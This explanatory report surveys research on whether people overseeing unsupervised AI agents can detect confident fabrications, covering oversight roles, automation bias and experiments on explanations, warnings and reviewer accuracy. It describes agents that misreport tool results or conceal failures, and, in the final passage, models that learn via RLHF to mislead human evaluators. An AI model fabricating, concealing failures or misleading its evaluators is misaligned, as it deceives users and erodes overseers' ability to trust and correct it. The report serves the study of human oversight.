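# Can people detect confident fabrications by AI agents that work unsupervised?

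## What it means to oversee an agent and to detect a fabrication

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. The model uses tools such as web search, files and code. People now use agents to write legal briefs, research papers, software and business reports, often while doing something else. The usual safeguard is human oversight, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines this as the means by which people monitor an automated system, validate its output, step in, or override it.

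An agent's output contains a fabrication when it presents something unreal as fact, such as a source that does not exist, a number nobody measured, or a step that never took place. The term does not imply that the agent intended to deceive. People overseeing an agent have to deal with fabrications, which look like any other sentence in the output.

### In, on and out of the loop

In an invented example, a company that makes heat pumps asks an agent for a report on the Polish market. The agent runs thirty searches, opens a couple of dozen web pages, downloads a spreadsheet, calculates a growth rate and writes twelve pages with forty footnotes. One of the web pages, a trade association's annual survey, fails to load. The agent still reports sales growth of 14.2 per cent for 2025 and cites the survey in a footnote.

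Whether a person could have noticed a fabrication depends on their role in overseeing the agent. The terms for these roles come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (a person is in the loop), those that fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that select targets and fire without any human input (out of the loop).

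A person in the loop of the market report approves each step. They see the request to open the survey, then the error message, then the request to write the section on growth. So they are shown the evidence, but they may no longer be reading the prompts by the fiftieth. A person on the loop watches a log and can stop the agent at any time, but the error message is one line among hundreds and the agent doesn't wait for approval. A person out of the loop receives only the PDF, which doesn't show that the survey page failed to load, and the footnote to the survey looks like the other thirty-nine.

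Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" obscure the real difference, which is causal. A person is in the loop if no output appears without their contribution, and on the loop if the output appears by default but they can prevent or change it. A compulsory sign-off therefore puts a person in the loop, however routine it has become. A person's role also depends on which process is being considered. A manager who must approve the PDF before it goes to the board is in the loop for the sending but was out of the loop for the research. The same applies to a law partner who signs a brief that an agent drafted overnight.

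Their scheme also considers whether the person can still act before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If the manager finds the bad figure the evening before the board meets, the manager can still correct this report, but a month later the manager can only change how the next one is made.

Describing a person as on the loop can also overstate their control. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of it. This matters because practice is moving away from having a person approve each action. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence grew. Some users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code,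 have already moved. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, new users let about 20 per cent of sessions run with every action approved automatically, and the share passes 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step but stepping in when something goes wrong.

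Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, partly because agents can misreport what their tools returned or produce reports that conceal failures. They want people to supervise agents while they run, but they also describe plans, tool calls and reasoning traces arriving faster than a person can review them. Theirs is a position paper, and it leaves open how badly a careful reader of finished work does.

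### Fabrication, misattribution and ordinary error

The 14.2 per cent is a fabrication. Suppose page five of the same report gives a 9 per cent fall in installation prices and cites a government study. The study does contain that figure, but for Germany. This is a misattribution, which is when a real number, quotation or source is attached to the wrong thing. Agents that write research papers do this with their own experimental results. Now suppose the growth rate on page eight is wrong because the calculation skipped a year. This is an ordinary error, of a kind people also make in spreadsheets.

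Each of these takes a different check to detect. A search exposes an invented source in a minute. An invented figure attributed to a real source takes longer, because somebody has to open the survey. The German price figure is harder still to detect, because a hurried reader is most likely to check only that the link works and the number is there. The error is visible only in the table's heading. Checking a source doesn't reveal the skipped year, so someone has to redo the sum.

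Researchers mostly call confident falsehoods hallucinations, but they use the word loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, 23 of whom agreed that the field should separate confident errors from answers that admit doubt. Four had done so in their own work.

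The distinction matters because a manager who reads "Perhaps around 14 per cent, but I could not open the survey" knows where to look, while one who reads "14.2 per cent" does not. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so it need not sound emphatic. Software also has trouble with confident errors. When the same researchers re-evaluated 14 recent methods for handling hallucinations, the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confidently wrong ones.

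### Why models state false things with confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three popular models each gave a different wrong title.

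Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text. They prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at sorting. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns that make sorting easy, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

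Sales growth in one country in one year is much like a person's birthday, in that a model usually can't infer it from other facts. An agent with a search tool can look it up, but if the page fails to load, any figure the agent reports must come from the model itself.

Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.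 An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9, so below that level, abstaining scores better.

Not everyone thinks better scoring could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, and evidence that training on human ratings favours answers people like to hear. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed database and a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. That is true, but such a program could not write a market report.

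### Counting what a reviewer catches

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer finds fabrications. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer notices. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. A detection rate alone means little, because a reviewer who flags every item would notice every error.

In a made-up example, an agent's reports contain 1,000 claims, 30 of them fabricated. A reviewer catches 40 per cent of the fabrications and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other claims.

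| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Sound claims | about 49 | about 921 | 970 |
| All claims | about 61 | about 939 | 1,000 |

The reviewer therefore catches 12 fabrications and misses 18, and only about one flag in five is correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer spends ten hours reducing the share of fabrications among accepted claims from 3 per cent to 1.9. A stern warning might make the same reviewer more suspicious, but if the reviewer then flags a larger share of both fabrications and sound claims, they have not become better at telling the two apart. That ability, called discrimination, is separate from how much the reviewer trusts claims overall.

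If the agent improves so that only 3 claims in 1,000 are fabrications, the same reviewer might catch one of them and would still flag about 50 sound claims. About one flag in forty would be right, and reviewers would start to doubt that checking is worth the effort. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raised this worry about current tools, warning that people might stop checking altogether if the tools are accurate often enough.

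Outside an invented example, nobody knows the total number of fabrications. Researchers get around this with planted errors, which are mistakes they insert deliberately so that they know what a reviewer should have caught. In real incidents, a court or a newspaper learns only about the fabrications that somebody noticed (the 12 in the example, but not the other 18), so even a long list of incidents cannot yield a detection rate.

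### Watching a machine that usually works

Psychologists and engineers studied the reviewer's problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. One of their main findings is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than they did with no system.

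*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the bias with AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis, though its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent prose makes the bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

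In the related out-of-the-loop performance problem, people who have been watching a process do worse when they have to take over than people who have been running it. The watchers' skills have faded, and they have lost track of what is going on. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, much of which is watching for rare faults. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

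Bainbridge also points out that the operator must check the work of a computer that was chosen because it does the job better than the operator. The operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls even that "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with. Strauch (2017), in a retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*, considered these problems still unresolved. He cited an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

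Not all of this carries over to someone reading a report. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, whereas the manager with the PDF can spend an afternoon checking one footnote. The half-hour limit applies to people watching a display, not to someone free to look things up. Bainbridge's remark about camouflage is the most relevant. Automatic control can compensate for a developing fault so smoothly that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If the market report had left a blank instead of giving 14.2 per cent, the failure would have been obvious.

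Bainbridge also wanted machines to use methods, and work at a pace, that people can follow, so that an operator who disagrees with a decision can trace how it was made. The equivalent for a written claim is provenance, the record of the source, file or run that produced it. A footnote alone would lead the manager only to a survey that the agent never read, but with the agent's log the manager could trace the growth figure to a page that never loaded.

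When nobody watches an agent work, the first person who can catch a fabrication is whoever first reads the result. How often that reader notices one depends on how much of the work they can see and what they can check it against besides the agent's own output. Noticing helps only if the reader can still stop the fabrication from having an effect.

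## How confident wording and long explanations affect readers

A person who reads an agent's report without opening its sources can judge it only by its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much a reader can learn from prose alone. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with an explanation for each, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

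Some participants read answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that runs from high-school to professional level. The rest read short answers by a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. These models date from 2022 to 2024 and are several generations old by late 2026. The researchers expected the multiple-choice questions to be too hard for most participants, who would have to judge by the explanation. They told the trivia group not to look anything up. No participants saw a reasoning trace or an argument for a different answer.

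### Calibration and discrimination

A language model gives every candidate for the next word a probability. When GPT-3.5 answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability it gave to the letter C relative to A, B and D. Steyvers and colleagues call this model confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Readers never saw these numbers, and the term human confidence refers to the readers' own estimates.

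Confidence is well calibrated if answers rated 80 per cent likely to be right are right 80 per cent of the time. To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted the ratings into bins by confidence. If *n* of the *N* ratings fall in a bin, that bin adds (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − share correct| to the error. Suppose a reader rates 60 answers at 90 per cent and 40 answers at 50 per cent, and 36 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right. The reader's confidence is 30 points too high for the first group and matches the share correct for the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's.

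The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the readers'. Subtracting 20 points from all of a reader's ratings changes the calibration error but not the AUC, so the two measures together can distinguish a more sceptical reader from a more discerning one.

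| Confidence rating | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

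With ordinary explanations, readers rated the right answer above the wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Ranking the answers by the models' internal probabilities put the right one higher about 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out most of the information in those probabilities about which answers to doubt. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better than the others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

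The calibration gap is less consistent. It was wide for the two older models and narrow for GPT-4o. It also depends on the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o correctly answered 63 per cent of the trivia questions in the experiment, but 85 per cent of those in the larger sample they came from. Someone who expected 85 per cent accuracy would look overconfident even if no explanation had misled them. The discrimination result is more robust because the AUC doesn't depend directly on the share of correct answers.

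### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The model wrote "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none.

The model chose its answer before writing the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. Readers were still more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers stated without any explanation. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test moderately favoured there being no real difference. Both scores are low partly because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence,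 so "I am sure" could appear on an answer the model had almost guessed.

A model's explanation may have little to do with what it computed. In one physics question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the model must choose which quantity the two carts then share. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. It gave a tidy account of momentum when prompted to sound sure, but when prompted to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together.

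Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why ordinary explanations sound so confident. One is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

Readers' confidence fell with each step down from "sure". The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the existing ratings where the two fit. For GPT-3.5 this meant "not sure" up to a probability of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. Discrimination improved for all three models, as the table shows, so matched wording did more than make readers doubtful.

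The reported improvement is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers is 0.649 instead of 0.694, still higher than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. Results were similar for another 81 people, who read ordinary explanations that the model had rewritten to sound either more or less certain.

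People in the multiple-choice groups also had to choose an answer themselves, and they sided with the model 82 per cent of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Matched wording did not improve their choices. It gave them a better idea of which answers to doubt, but they had no better answers of their own. A manager who has the source document and time to read it is in a better position, because they can check a figure they doubt. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the results hold for long documents.

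Another experiment from 2024 did find that expressions of doubt improved people's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that people followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Higher accuracy is better evidence than lower trust that people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't quite prove it. Accuracy can also rise when the AI expresses doubt equally often about right and wrong answers, if enough of its answers are wrong.

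### Warnings that lower trust

Most AI products show the same notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", however confident the model is. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning has more effect. In their preregistered experiment, 500 US adults looked at five scripted health conversations with replies from ChatGPT. One group saw only the usual notice at the bottom of the screen. The others first worked through a set of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply. Some sets focused on health, and some also explained how language models come to produce such replies.

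Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards, a fall of about 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while explaining the mechanism made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, with confidence averaging 3.85 for people who saw them and 3.97 for people who saw only the notice.

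People became more sceptical, but nobody knows whether they became better at spotting bad answers, because Zhou and colleagues never asked them to judge whether a reply was right. No medical professional had checked the ChatGPT replies either, so the researchers had no verified answers to score people against.

One participant already knew that AI was not fully accurate but wrote, "I did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Another had thought some of the bad replies were fine until the card explained the problem. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Those who scored lowest on a short test of AI knowledge had the most trust to begin with, and their trust fell furthest. Only people with high scores became more confident about when to rely on AI after seeing the cards.

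### How people recognise an error

A general warning doesn't tell readers which sentence to check, so they have to look for signs of error in the text. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, using open questions about their experiences. Of those who used language models, 68 per cent said they had encountered hallucinations. Of these, 58 per cent named poor content as the main sign, describing answers that were inconsistent or plainly wrong. Another 5 per cent relied on intuition and common sense.

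Like reports of real incidents, these replies cover only the errors that somebody noticed. One respondent acknowledged this, writing, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". If readers usually spot errors because the content is poor, they will probably miss a larger share of them as models write better. The effect of length in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also suggests this, since a longer explanation looks like better work.

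Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to look for signs of recognition in the brains of 27 people, aged 19 to 30, as they checked an AI model's descriptions of pictures. Participants looked at a picture for six seconds, read one sentence about it word by word, and then judged whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error, such as an object that wasn't in the picture or the wrong number of something.

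Unlike the readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had seen for themselves what the text described. They judged 84 per cent of the sentences correctly, and their accuracy on the different kinds of error ranged from 86 to 91 per cent. These figures imply that they missed roughly one error in eight and wrongly rejected about one correct sentence in five.

Zhu and colleagues found that when people recognised an error, the wrong word produced a stronger brain response than correct words did, starting about a tenth of a second after the word appeared. When people missed the error, there was no statistically significant difference. The researchers also trained software to detect errors from the brain recordings. It separated recognised errors from correct words well, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.94, but did hardly better than chance on missed errors.

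A missed error may still leave a trace in the brain. The experiment could detect only medium-to-large differences, and each person missed only about seven errors, so the averages are noisy. Between about 0.3 and 0.55 seconds after the word appeared, the response to missed errors did not differ reliably from the response to recognised ones either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may register a conflict without becoming aware of it. The recordings can't confirm or rule this out, and they contain no clear evidence of an unconscious signal that a reader could learn to notice.

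### When people resist a confident machine

Besides wording, a developer can show confidence by printing a probability, drawing a slider or colour-coding answers for doctors by their likely accuracy. In two experiments that used numbers or sliders, people gave the machine's confident judgements less weight than they deserved.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, analysed the judgements of 373 people who read short personal accounts, for instance of a car accident or an operation, and decided whether each was true or a lie. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector, shown as a mark on a scale from −50 (a lie) to 50 (the truth). A mark further from the middle meant more confidence. The detector was right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for the others. Participants gave their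 own verdicts on the same scale.

People departed further from the accurate detector's verdicts when it was confident, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They resisted accusations most. When the detector called an account a lie, they placed their own mark an average of 19 points nearer the truthful end, compared with 5 points the other way when it called an account true.

Part of this is probably arithmetic, because someone who always answers near the middle of the scale will be furthest from the detector when it is most confident. When Loconte and colleagues analysed only the size of people's departures from the detector, the departures still grew with its confidence for accusations of lying but not for verdicts of truthfulness. With the accurate detector, confidence made no overall difference to their size. The researchers think some of the resistance may also come from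 the social consequences of calling somebody a liar, which questioning a footnote does not have.

Resisting the detector did not make people more accurate. The accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90, but people who could see its verdicts reached only 0.76. With the inaccurate detector, they reached 0.57, which was not reliably better than the detector's own 0.54. People who thought they were better at the task than the detector tended to depart from its verdicts more.

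In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a similar underuse of AI in fact-checking and identified the cause of most of it. In the first stage of their experiment, run in 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and saw GPT-4o's probability that each one was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that statements marked 80 per cent were true about 80 per cent of the time, and told participants so. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

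Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI on statements it rated as equally likely to be true or false, getting 62 per cent of them right. But when the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it. Their main problem was overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. In a later analysis in the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while teaching people to weigh the AI's estimates correctly would add only 0.1.

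The same participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement that it rated as certainly true than on one that it rated as a toss-up. This did little harm in this experiment. In a second stage, new participants judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without them. The quality of their own evidence was nearly the same overall, but slightly worse with the estimates on statements that the AI considered very likely false.

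Spending less effort on confident estimates makes sense when those given with 95 per cent confidence are right about 95 per cent of the time, as was roughly the case in this experiment. When a claim is fabricated, confidence no longer indicates accuracy. The invented 14.2 per cent in the heat-pump report is stated as a certainty but has no source, and a reader who has learned to hurry past confident claims would probably miss it. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this kind of misleading confidence.

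A reader who is poor at telling true claims from false will both reject some sound claims and accept some false ones. The participants who overruled GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and did slightly worse than the models made the first mistake, and those who believed a wrong answer because it came with a long explanation made the second.

When a model is more accurate, people may add little to its accuracy or even reduce it. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 86.4 per cent of a sample of the statements right when it could search the web. They predicted that people who saw its estimates and made the final decision would get 83.0 per cent right, assuming they responded as the 2024 participants had. The best division of labour, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, would reach 86.7 per cent,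 hardly more than the AI alone.

Steyvers and colleagues' method for matching wording to confidence is also harder to use with newer models, because it starts from a model's internal probabilities, which reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Sol do not readily provide. Agarwal and colleagues had to ask Sol to state a probability instead, and the figures it gave often looked rounded. When they asked GPT-4o in the same way, it got 67.5 per cent of the statements right, compared with 73.3 per cent when they used its internal probabilities.

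## Reviewers given arguments, reasoning and web search

AI products increasingly accompany an answer with the model's reasoning or a summary of it, a written justification, or links to web pages. This material matters most to people who can't work out the answer themselves, and it helps them only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. A justification that reads equally well for right and wrong answers can raise readers' confidence, as longer explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, without helping them identify the wrong answers.

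### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of material on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

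Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also read R1's reasoning trace, the text the model produces before its answer, and the third read a short summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, generated by a different model, DeepSeek V3, with arguments that the answer was right. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, also generated by V3, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

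Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Someone who accepted every answer in this experiment would score 50 per cent, and someone who accepted only one answer that happened to be right would score zero. The measure therefore means little without recall, the share of right answers that a person accepts.

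| Material shown with the answer | False trust | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.8% | 60.9% | 54.2% |
| Summary of reasoning | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.6% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 60.4% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

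People who read the trace and people who read the two-sided explanation were equally accurate, at about 60 per cent, but they made different mistakes. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is roughly the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Readers of the trace accepted about three quarters of the right answers and rejected 46 per cent of the wrong ones. Readers of the two-sided explanation accepted about two thirds of the right answers and rejected 53 per cent of the wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore better than the trace for finding fabrications, but it leads to more false alarms.

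Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. The group that saw no explanation had the highest false trust, which they attribute to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. People who read the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as that group but accepted many more right ones, so they seem to have learned something from it. The criticism fits one-sided explanations better, because these made people more willing to accept both wrong and right answers.

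None of these rankings is secure. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between the trace and the two-sided explanation amounts to about seven judgements, which chance could easily produce. Even the best groups did only ten percentage points better than random guessing. On problems that people said they could not solve, they were slightly more accurate with the trace (58.9 per cent) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7 per cent). They were more accurate with the two-sided explanation only on problems they thought they might solve with more time.

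The participants also said that 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, although V3 had written these afterwards without seeing R1's reasoning. They said the same of only 56.5 per cent of the actual traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent accepted and 67 per cent judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. Most of the answers that came with a confusing trace were wrong, so the confusion may have worked as a warning, which a neat justification written afterwards removes.

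A sample two-sided explanation suggests how a case against an answer could help. R1 had solved an integral correctly. V3's case for the answer works through the calculation, while its case against lists mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but identifies none in R1's solution. An attentive reader could take the lack of a specific objection as evidence that the answer was correct, but the experiment can't show whether anyone did.

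### When people know the system is usually right

Readers of an agent's report know that usually less than half of it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Modulo Research, studied people who knew that the AI system was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The system was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so anyone who copied its answers would score 75 per cent. A method of review is worth the effort only if reviewers who use it score higher.

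In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People made a guess, talked to a version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer.

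People got 55 per cent right on their own. After talking to the model, those who had not seen the arguments got 69 per cent, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who had seen them got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and their improvement was not significantly different from the other group's. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both sides answered more correctly, and they did no worse on the rest. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it used only one question per person, but the result agrees with the pattern for two-sided explanations in the exam experiment. The model answered three quarters of the questions correctly, so a gain on the remaining quarter has little effect on the total.

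Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model had initially chosen a wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the person had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. The researchers note that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent.

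The second study gave people web access and much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they assigned a probability to each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their probabilities, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using any other AI. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer.

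The people with the suggested questions got 73 per cent right and those without got 74 per cent. Again, neither group scored higher than it would have by copying the model. Individual scores were close to the averages, as one would expect if most people usually sided with the model.

Online research made people more confident in the model's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. So the research was somewhat informative, but it misled people when the model was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of the study, when people earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

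In the version of the work published by AAAI, an AI research association, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote some of people's explanations for these mistakes. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another found the legal question too hard to follow and sided with the AI because it was usually right.

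The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Some of it could also be sound reasoning from a poor search. Finding no contradiction is a good reason to be more confident if the search would normally turn one up. But it is much weaker evidence when the searcher is a non-expert with 20 minutes to learn about surgery or Lojban, who will often miss a contradiction that exists. GPT-4's suggested questions did not solve this problem. For the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

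A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Capable researchers might therefore do better if they investigate a question before reading the AI's answer, though ten people are too few to establish this.

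An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and it requires no skill at detecting the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only two simple methods with lay judges, so their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods.

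### Models trained to win approval

Developers commonly train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. If raters overlook certain kinds of errors, this process could teach the language model to make them.

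Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage, along with the model's argument for that answer. They could consult the passage, but it was several thousand words long, too long to read in three minutes. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

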